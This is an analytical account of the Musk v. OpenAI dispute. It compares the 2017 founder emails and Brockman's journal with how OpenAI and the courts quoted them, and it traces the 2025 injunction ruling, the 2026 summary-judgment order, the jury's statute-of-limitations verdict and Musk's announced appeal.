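The phrase "absolute control" comes from Brockman and Sutskever, and Musk does not use it in any of the emails in the December post. They used it to describe where his terms might lead, and they acknowledged his "current intent to the contrary". OpenAI quoted that acknowledgement but still wrote in its heading that Musk demanded absolute control.

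They also had doubts about Altman. They wrote that they could not fully trust his judgment because they did not understand his "cost function", meaning what he was really trying to achieve. They said his reasons for wanting the title of chief executive had changed. They asked him, "Is AGI truly your primary motivation?" and how AGI connected to his political goals. But they credited him with standing his ground on long-term control when they had not. They blamed themselves for letting the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and for not pushing on control because their equity looked good enough. OpenAI published all of this in the full thread but quoted none of it in its commentary.

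Musk replied nine minutes later. "Guys, I've had enough," he wrote. They could do something on their own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit, and he would stop funding it until they had made "a firm commitment to stay". Otherwise he was "just being a fool" who was paying for their start-up. He soon added that he was not pressing them to accept the earlier terms, which were "no longer on the table". Altman wrote back, "i remain enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" (OpenAI's copy has the same time, 2:17 p.m., on all three replies. The court copy puts Altman's on the following morning, which is more believable.)

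OpenAI's commentary includes "Discussions are over" and the line about the earlier terms. It leaves out the two passages in the thread that help Musk most, which are the choice he gave them and Altman's enthusiasm.

### Whether the founders recommitted to the nonprofit

Musk answers the December post by saying that the talks failed and everyone went back to the nonprofit. The emails of 22 September, which are in the court release but not in either of OpenAI's posts, give him some support. Zilis told him that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the nonprofit and knew they "would need to provide a guarantee" that they would not go off and do something else. He replied, "Ok." That evening she reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". Altman had also mentioned that a funder, Holden Karnofsky, disliked the move to a for-profit and might give more if OpenAI dropped it.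 Altman put the amount at $100 million, but nothing was firm.

*The truth Elon left out* (2026), OpenAI's reply to this, says that in early October Zilis passed on what Musk meant by commitment: two more board seats for himself, a promise from Brockman and Sutskever not to quit for some period, and an agreement not to poach staff. It says they considered these terms but never accepted them. If that is right, Musk never got the guarantee he had asked for, and Zilis's wording on 22 September suggests that he did not yet have it then. Still, all three men had told him within two days that they wanted to keep the nonprofit, and he could reasonably have believed them. Brockman's private journal, which became public during the lawsuit, bears on whether he meant it.

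Ortutay dates Musk's contributions, roughly $38 million, to between December 2015 and May 2017. He usually gave quarterly, so the next payment would have been due in the middle of the talks, which fits OpenAI's claim that he withheld funding. But Bloomberg reported that he kept paying OpenAI's office rent until 2020.

### Tesla and the exit

OpenAI says that after the talks Musk proposed moving it into Tesla, with an immediate budget of $1 billion that would then grow exponentially. It published no document from 2017 with this offer. Its staff did not want to work at Tesla, so the founders looked elsewhere, and by January 2018 they were considering an initial coin offering (ICO), a public sale of newly created digital tokens. They aimed to raise $10 billion through a for-profit subsidiary, and OpenAI says Musk agreed to the offering in mid-January. By 31 January he opposed it and predicted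 "a massive loss of credibility" for everyone involved.

In the same email he predicted OpenAI's "certain failure". OpenAI's timeline adds the condition "unless we merged into Tesla", which he did not write. He saw two possible paths, "a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla AI", and perhaps both at once. Expanding OpenAI would need "a major increase in funds donated" and stronger board members. Four months after the for-profit talks, Musk still described OpenAI's growth in terms of donations, and Brockman still hoped to keep it a nonprofit.

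Musk settled on Tesla alone about fourteen hours later, when he forwarded the "cash cow" email. The text of OpenAI's March post did not name the email's writer, but the court copy shows that it was Karpathy, in the same message that warned Musk about publishing research for Google to copy. Karpathy estimated that DeepMind might be costing Google half a billion dollars a year, which Google could easily afford and OpenAI could not. He considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit but advised against relying on it. He expected it to attract investors, but thought that building a product from scratch would take years and distract from research, and that the investors might push in the wrong direction. Tesla already had cars, a supply chain and onboard computers. He thought that with OpenAI's help it might have full self-driving in two or three years, sell far more vehicles, and spend the revenue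 on AI. He saw no other route to "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

OpenAI cites this email as proof that Musk accepted the need for profit. He did, but he was endorsing an argument against an independent for-profit OpenAI. Later events also went against Karpathy's forecast, as Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI's new for-profit arm the next year.

Musk said goodbye to the staff on 20 February 2018, but on 25 March Zilis told him that he was "still technically on the board" and should send Altman a one-line resignation. In the same message, about a year before OpenAI created its capped-profit company, she described a plan to let large companies invest for a return capped at 50 times their money. In April she told him that the plan would involve a "rather unique subsidiary structure".

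On 17 December Altman sent Musk a research update that mentioned a computing deal with Microsoft and offered to talk about fundraising. Musk answered "Sounds good" and suggested meeting. Nine days later he sent the "billions per year" email, in which he also put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without dramatic change at "0%. Not 1%". Altman testified that the email was "burned into my memory", according to Quartz (2026). Musk wrote about money and execution and did not mention legal structure. He probably expected OpenAI to fail, though one can argue that he must have expected it to take investors, since nobody donates billions a year.

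Altman sent Musk the draft announcement of the capped-profit company on 6 March 2019. OpenAI says that Musk's "only feedback" was a request to be explicit that he had no financial interest in the for-profit arm. According to the court emails, Musk sent that request on 11 March with a Bloomberg story whose headline called OpenAI a group "Co-Founded by Elon Musk", and Altman answered "on it" within minutes. Musk was reacting to the press coverage and keeping his distance from the company, but he had read or could have read the full plan, and none of the released emails contains an objection to it.

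Musk objected in October 2022, texting Altman that he was "disturbed" by OpenAI's $20 billion valuation and calling it "a bait and switch". Altman replied that "this feels bad" and reminded Musk that he had turned down equity when the capped-profit company began. Altman had consulted Zilis that morning, and she also remembered the offer.

### Control, profit and the public

OpenAI says Musk objected to losing control, not to profit. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) reported that Altman testified Musk wanted both control and profit. Musk said he had been open to a small for-profit "as long as the tail didn't wag the dog", and that Brockman and Sutskever's letter was the "final straw" because they had gone back on their agreement. In Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026), he says they really wanted as many shares as possible.

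Their own letter gives that accusation some basis. But the company discussed in 2017 does not look like a small addition to the nonprofit. Brockman and Sutskever wanted it to raise between $200 million and $1 billion at the start, more than the nonprofit ever raised in donations, and Musk wanted over half of the company and the top job. In his 2022 text, he also described his gifts as an investor would, calling them "almost all the seed, A and most of B round funding".

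In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz sides with Altman on the split, judging that Altman's "telling of these events is the more accurate one". Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thinks Altman lies a lot, so his support carries more weight than a friend's would. He was commenting on a long New Yorker investigation and did not go through the emails one by one. The New Yorker article also includes a detail that is awkward for Altman. He became chief executive, the title Brockman and Sutskever had asked him about, after privately promising them that he would resign if they both wanted him to, and the board learned of this only later.

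Several legal scholars think that what Musk wanted is mostly irrelevant. Understanding AI's *There may only be two people who can stop OpenAI's for-profit pivot* quotes Dana Brakman Reiser of Brooklyn Law School, who called him "surely the wrong person" to bring a lawsuit. A gift no longer belongs to the donor, and the power to act for the public lies with the attorneys general of Delaware and California. Geeta Kohli Tewari of Delaware Law School similarly told Fortune (2025) that without a binding contract, a donor has no say over whether a nonprofit converts.

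This hurts Musk's lawsuit, but it also weakens OpenAI's use of the emails. If a donor's wishes cannot bind a charity, they cannot release it from its duties either. In the open letter *Not for Private Gain* (2025), legal experts, nonprofit representatives and former OpenAI employees asked the two attorneys general to judge the restructuring by the charitable purpose in OpenAI's articles of incorporation. Whether Musk wanted 60% of a company in 2017 is irrelevant to that test.

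Musk's wishes do matter to a claim of fraud, which is the main way around the rule about donors. Sam Brunson, who teaches nonprofit law at Loyola University Chicago, explained to Roytburg (2026), in *Musk vs. Altman*, that Musk had to show that someone lied to him when he gave the money. Brunson thought that would take an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary. The September 2017 emails contain no such promise. Brunson also pointed out that charities may earn profits as long as they don't distribute them to shareholders, and that OpenAI's nonprofit still exists.

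OpenAI makes the same point about its present structure, in which the nonprofit controls the public benefit corporation and holds a stake that OpenAI valued at about $130 billion in January 2026. The New Yorker's reporters were less impressed. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, they put the stake at 26% and noted that all but one of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. Alnoor Ebrahim, who studies how mission-driven organizations govern themselves, argued in Tufts Now's *Elon Musk Lost, but Did the Public Interest Lose Too?* (2026) that Musk's loss left open how the public should hold such companies to account.

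## How the courts used the emails

### The injunction ruling of March 2025

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers first considered the emails on 4 March 2025, when she refused to block OpenAI's restructuring before trial. Most of Musk's requests failed for reasons unrelated to the emails, such as a lack of evidence that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed to keep investors away from rivals. His request to stop the conversion depended on whether his donations had created a charitable trust. To show that they had, he submitted seven emails and exchanges from 2015 to 2017, along with some of his later posts on X.

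The judge called the emails "highly suggestive", but by her summaries only two of the seven mention a nonprofit: Altman's plan of June 2015, to which Musk answered "Agree on all", and the exchange of September 2017 in which Musk refused to be "a fool" who paid for the others' start-up. In the rest, for example, Musk congratulates the team, worries about DeepMind, and approves Brockman's account of OpenAI's aims. They are good evidence of a shared purpose but weaker evidence that Musk attached a condition to his money. His posts on X add little, because he wrote them in 2023 and 2024, years after his last payment.

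OpenAI had argued that nobody solicited Musk's donations on such terms. The US District Court for the Northern District of California disagreed, because Altman and Brockman had reassured Musk about their motives when he seemed upset. But Judge Gonzalez Rogers also cited evidence that Musk himself had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit. This was the main claim of OpenAI's December post, but she gave it one sentence and cited an exhibit to Musk's own complaint. She treated the evidence as a reason for doubt rather than as a refutation of his claim. She called the question of whether a trust existed "a toss-up", which is not enough for a preliminary injunction.

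That February, Musk and a group of investors had offered $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets. The judge said she did not need to consider the offer, but that it undermined his claim that a transfer would do irreparable harm.

Opponents of the restructuring still found encouragement in the ruling. Gonzalez Rogers wrote that if a trust did exist, preventing a breach would serve the public interest, and that Altman and Brockman had made "foundational commitments" not to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. Two commentators, Garrison Lovely and Rob Wiblin, thought her doubt was mainly about standing, meaning whether Musk was the right person to bring the case. If so, the attorneys general of California and Delaware could bring a stronger version of it. A pseudonymous writer on the Effective Altruism Forum disputed their reading in *A different take on the Musk v OpenAI preliminary injunction*, and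 the ruling supports the writer. The judge found in a footnote that Musk's standing was sufficient for the time being. She doubted whether a trust existed, and an attorney general relying on the same emails would have faced the same doubt.

The judge offered to hold an early trial on the core claims in the fall of 2025. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, accepted at once and said he looked forward to a jury confirming that Altman had taken the money knowing it was for the public's benefit, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity* (2025). The trial did not start until April 2026.

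### The order of January 2026

In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) asked for summary judgment, a ruling without a trial. A judge can grant this only if there is no genuine dispute about any fact that matters, and must read the evidence in the way that most favors the side opposing the request. Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California refused in her *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, dated 15 January 2026. She ruled that a jury could find that someone had deceived Musk, but did not make that finding herself.

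The judge also rejected OpenAI's argument that Musk, as a donor, had no standing to enforce a charitable trust. California courts had already let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles over a professorship the donor had funded, and she thought Musk's position was similar. The remaining question was whether he had attached the two conditions he claimed, that OpenAI stay nonprofit and open source. The conditions mattered because a gift can create a trust if it is for a specific purpose, such as medical research at a hospital, but not if it is for the hospital's general purposes.

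The most damaging new evidence came from Brockman's private journal, which Musk's lawyers obtained through discovery. In September 2017, during the for-profit talks, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics". On 6 November, about six weeks after telling Zilis he would like to continue with the nonprofit, he wrote that he and Sutskever "truly want the b-corp". Days later he added that "it would be nice to be making the billions".

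The judge thought a jury could read the journal as evidence that Brockman meant to deceive Musk. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* quoted the most damaging line, in which Brockman wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later, "then it was a lie".

### What OpenAI's longer excerpts change

OpenAI replied the day after the order with *The truth Elon left out*, which put passages from Musk's court filing beside longer extracts from the same documents.

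Its best example is a set of notes from a call in September 2017. Musk's lawyers had written that he insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". In the notes, Musk asks how to "transition from non-profit to something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor", expects the new entity to be a "B-corp or C-corp", and ends the call by promising to work out the details of the B-corp the next day. So he was talking about leaving the nonprofit form, and the word "remain" came from his lawyers. Gonzalez Rogers had used the shorter version in her order, which states, in a section she describes as undisputed unless otherwise noted, that Musk insisted OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor".

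OpenAI also overstated its case when it said that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", with a nonprofit and a for-profit. Today the nonprofit controls the company, but in the notes Musk says only that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", and nobody proposes putting it in charge. Sutskever preferred a new entity "beholden to the mission" to keeping the nonprofit beside an ordinary company, and Musk agreed.

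The context of the "lie" passage matters more. Brockman wrote in his journal that they "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit". Musk's filing went from the lie straight to a later part of the entry, skipping the lines about what they could say instead, which was that "right now we have these concerns" and that they wanted to see how much money they could raise. Brockman was trying to avoid making a false promise. OpenAI says the promise was the commitment Musk had asked for in October, and that Brockman and Sutskever never gave it.

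This makes the sentence about a lie much less damaging, but not what Brockman wrote a little further down. "The true answer is that we want him out," he wrote, and he predicted that Musk's story "will correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end", because they were "still wanting to do the for profit just without him". OpenAI answers that their preference for a B-corp "was not a secret" and that Musk and his staff knew about it. The journal does show Brockman discussing with Zilis how a nonprofit could ever raise billions. But Brockman thought they were hiding their wish to do it without Musk, and OpenAI offered no document showing that they told Musk this.

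Brockman wrote the line about stealing the nonprofit after a meeting with Musk that had gone well. By his account, Musk doubted that anyone would give them $10 billion but was "super supportive of us trying", and offered to give up his own title if it would attract a donor. Brockman then wrote that "it'd be wrong to steal the non-profit from him" and that converting it without him would be "pretty morally bankrupt". In context, he was deciding what he ought not to do rather than confessing to a plan. The line still hurts OpenAI, because it describes a conversion without Musk as a kind of theft, and sixteen months later OpenAI set up a for-profit arm without him. The comparison between the two is weaker because Musk had left the board by then and Altman had sent him the plans.

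OpenAI also made cuts. A bracketed ellipsis separates the passage about honesty from the account of the meeting, and the post omits the $1 billion question and the remark about "making the billions". Those two lines suggest that money was among Brockman's motives, and the longer extracts do not change that.

The timing of Musk's donations was also a problem for his fraud claim. He had given about $38 million by the judge's count in this order (she had put it at more than $44 million the year before), most of it before anyone reassured him in September 2017. Just under $10 million of it came after he left the board, all for office rent. So even if the reassurances were false, they can explain only about a quarter of his donations.

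One document in the order supports Musk and does not depend on anyone's journal. In March 2018 Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture, and Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote to colleagues, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Scott, who had no stake in the founders' quarrel, assumed that the donors would object. He could not imagine that they had funded an open effort so that it could become a closed, for-profit one.

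### The emails at the trial

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. By the end, the jury had to consider claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (keeping a benefit that one ought in fairness to give back) against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, and a claim that Microsoft had aided the breach. It did not have to consider the fraud claims, for which the journal mattered most.

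Musk testified first. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) described how his lawyers used messages from 2015 to try to prove the condition on his gifts. Altman had asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk had replied that governance was "critical". Weeks later Altman wrote that he planned a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on developing AI safely and distributing it widely. These messages are better evidence than most of what the judge saw in 2025, because Musk raised a concern before giving money and Altman then described what the money would fund.

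Musk himself proposed a company that November, in the "C corp" email. The email does not contradict his testimony that he chose not to start OpenAI as a for-profit, but it makes it hard to argue that he gave money on condition that there would never be a company.

Musk's "fool" email of September 2017 was useful to both sides. It is his clearest written statement of a condition, and Altman answered it by praising the nonprofit. It also shows how little Musk trusted the others by then. In pre-trial testimony he had said he began to suspect in 2017 that he was "being swindled", and OpenAI used this to argue that he had known enough to sue years earlier. In January, Gonzalez Rogers had decided that a suspicion followed by reassurances did not settle that question, and left it to the jury.

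The trial dealt at length with Brockman's journal. Musk's lawyers told jurors that Brockman now held a stake worth $30 billion, 30 times the $1 billion he had asked about reaching. They also argued that the deals with Microsoft had left the nonprofit without meaningful resources. OpenAI replied that the nonprofit's stake in the company was worth roughly $200 billion, and that Musk's gifts had been too general to create a trust.

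Altman and Brockman said Musk was suing out of resentment at failing to get control of OpenAI, and to hold back a competitor. Altman's testimony about Musk's children and the emails about the board gave jurors some reason to believe this. With the jury out of the room, the judge called the trial "a gigantic irony" because Musk was warning about the dangers of a for-profit OpenAI while building a for-profit AI company himself.

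### The deadline and the verdict

The verdict form had eight questions. According to MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict in Musk v OpenAI* (2026), the first questions asked whether Musk had sued too late, and a yes could end the jury's work there.

The statutes of limitations gave Musk three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as FindLaw explained. Each period began when he discovered the wrong he complained of, or had reason to discover it, even if OpenAI had committed it earlier. A claim was therefore too late if he knew enough before a cutoff date. He sued on 5 August 2024, so the cutoffs were 5 August 2021 for breach of charitable trust and 5 August 2022 for unjust enrichment. He added Microsoft on 14 November 2024, so the cutoff for that claim was 14 November 2021. (MLex's summary gives August 2021 for everything except the Microsoft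 claim, without a separate date for unjust enrichment.)

| Date | Document or cutoff | What it shows about Musk's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2017 | For-profit talks and the "fool" email | He knew the others wanted a company and suspected their motives |
| 31 August 2018 | Altman sends him draft terms for the for-profit arm | He had the plan, but did not reply |
| 26 December 2018 | His "billions per year" email | He knew OpenAI needed far more money; nothing about its structure |
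| 6–11 March 2019 | Draft announcement, and his request to deny any financial interest | He knew the for-profit arm existed |
| September 2020 | His public comment that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI | He believed it had lost its independence |
| *5 August 2021* | *Cutoff: charitable trust* | |
| *14 November 2021* | *Cutoff: Microsoft* | |
| *5 August 2022* | *Cutoff: unjust enrichment* | |
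| October 2022 | His "bait and switch" texts to Altman | He objected to the $20 billion valuation |

If Musk had reason to know of the breach by 11 March 2019, the three-year limit on his trust claim ran out in March 2022, more than two years before he sued. If he first had reason to know in October 2022, he had until October 2025 to bring the trust claim and until October 2024 to bring the unjust enrichment claim. In that case he met both deadlines, the one for unjust enrichment by about two months.

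The documents from 2018 to 2020 are much stronger evidence of when Musk noticed the problem than the 2017 emails that take up so much of OpenAI's posts. The 2017 emails show that Musk knew what the others wanted, but OpenAI had not yet created a for-profit arm or moved anything into it. By March 2019 Musk knew that the arm existed and was worried enough about the publicity to ask Altman for a disclaimer. In September 2020 he complained in public that OpenAI seemed "the opposite of open". This is hard to reconcile with the idea that he first noticed the problem two years later.

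Musk argued that OpenAI had changed gradually and told him only part of it. In March 2019 Altman wrote to him that investors "should never expect a profit". The judge found no evidence that Altman told him how high the limit on their returns was (it was "north of $250 billion") or told him that OpenAI had moved "substantially all" of the nonprofit's intellectual property into the new arm. This is a serious argument, because someone could accept a small, limited subsidiary and still object to one that absorbed the whole laboratory. But Musk's account of when he found out changed. In pretrial filings he said it was in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public, but at trial he said it was in late 2022. Either date would have been late enough to save his claims.

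OpenAI presented evidence at trial that Musk knew of the change by 2021, according to FindLaw. The defendants also argued that OpenAI had spent his donations long before the three-year period began.

On 18 May 2026 all nine jurors agreed with OpenAI. They took less than two hours according to Michigan Public (2026), and about 90 minutes according to Gold and Delouya of CNN. The jury was advisory, so its verdict did not bind the judge, but she accepted it immediately. She said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it and that she had been ready to dismiss the case on the spot.

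Some reports made the verdict sound broader than it was. Law360 opened by saying that the jury had cleared OpenAI of breaching the trust, though it then explained that the claims had come too late. FindLaw wrote that jurors had concluded Musk was aware that OpenAI was no longer a nonprofit, but they could rule against him without finding that he knew, if he should have discovered the breach in time. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026) was more exact. The jurors did not decide whether a charitable trust existed, whether anyone had breached it, or whether Musk's attempts to hire OpenAI's staff for a rival should count against him. Their verdict also doesn't show which of the documents persuaded them.

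### The appeal

Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit federal appeals court. "The only question is WHEN they did it!" he wrote of the alleged theft. The jury had just decided against him on when he knew about it. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that the judge suggested an appeal would be difficult because the date on which Musk knew enough is a matter of fact. Appeals courts rarely overturn a trial judge's findings of fact.

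Whether Musk had filed the appeal was still unconfirmed in December 2026. The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026) reports only his announcement that he would appeal, although its headline implies he already had. An appeal that reached the Ninth Circuit that summer, reported in MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), belongs to a different case, in which xAI accuses OpenAI of taking trade secrets. Procedural rules may have delayed Musk. The judge had split his lawsuit in two and left the antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims for later, and a party usually can't appeal until there is a final judgment on all the claims, unless the judge enters one on part of the case.

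OpenAI says on a page titled *The truth about Elon Musk and OpenAI* that "the court has affirmed" the verdict. Lawyers normally use "affirmed" when an appeals court upholds a lower court's decision, and OpenAI names no appeals ruling. It probably means Gonzalez Rogers's statement from the bench on 18 May that the court would "accept the jury's findings as its own". She also promised a short written ruling.
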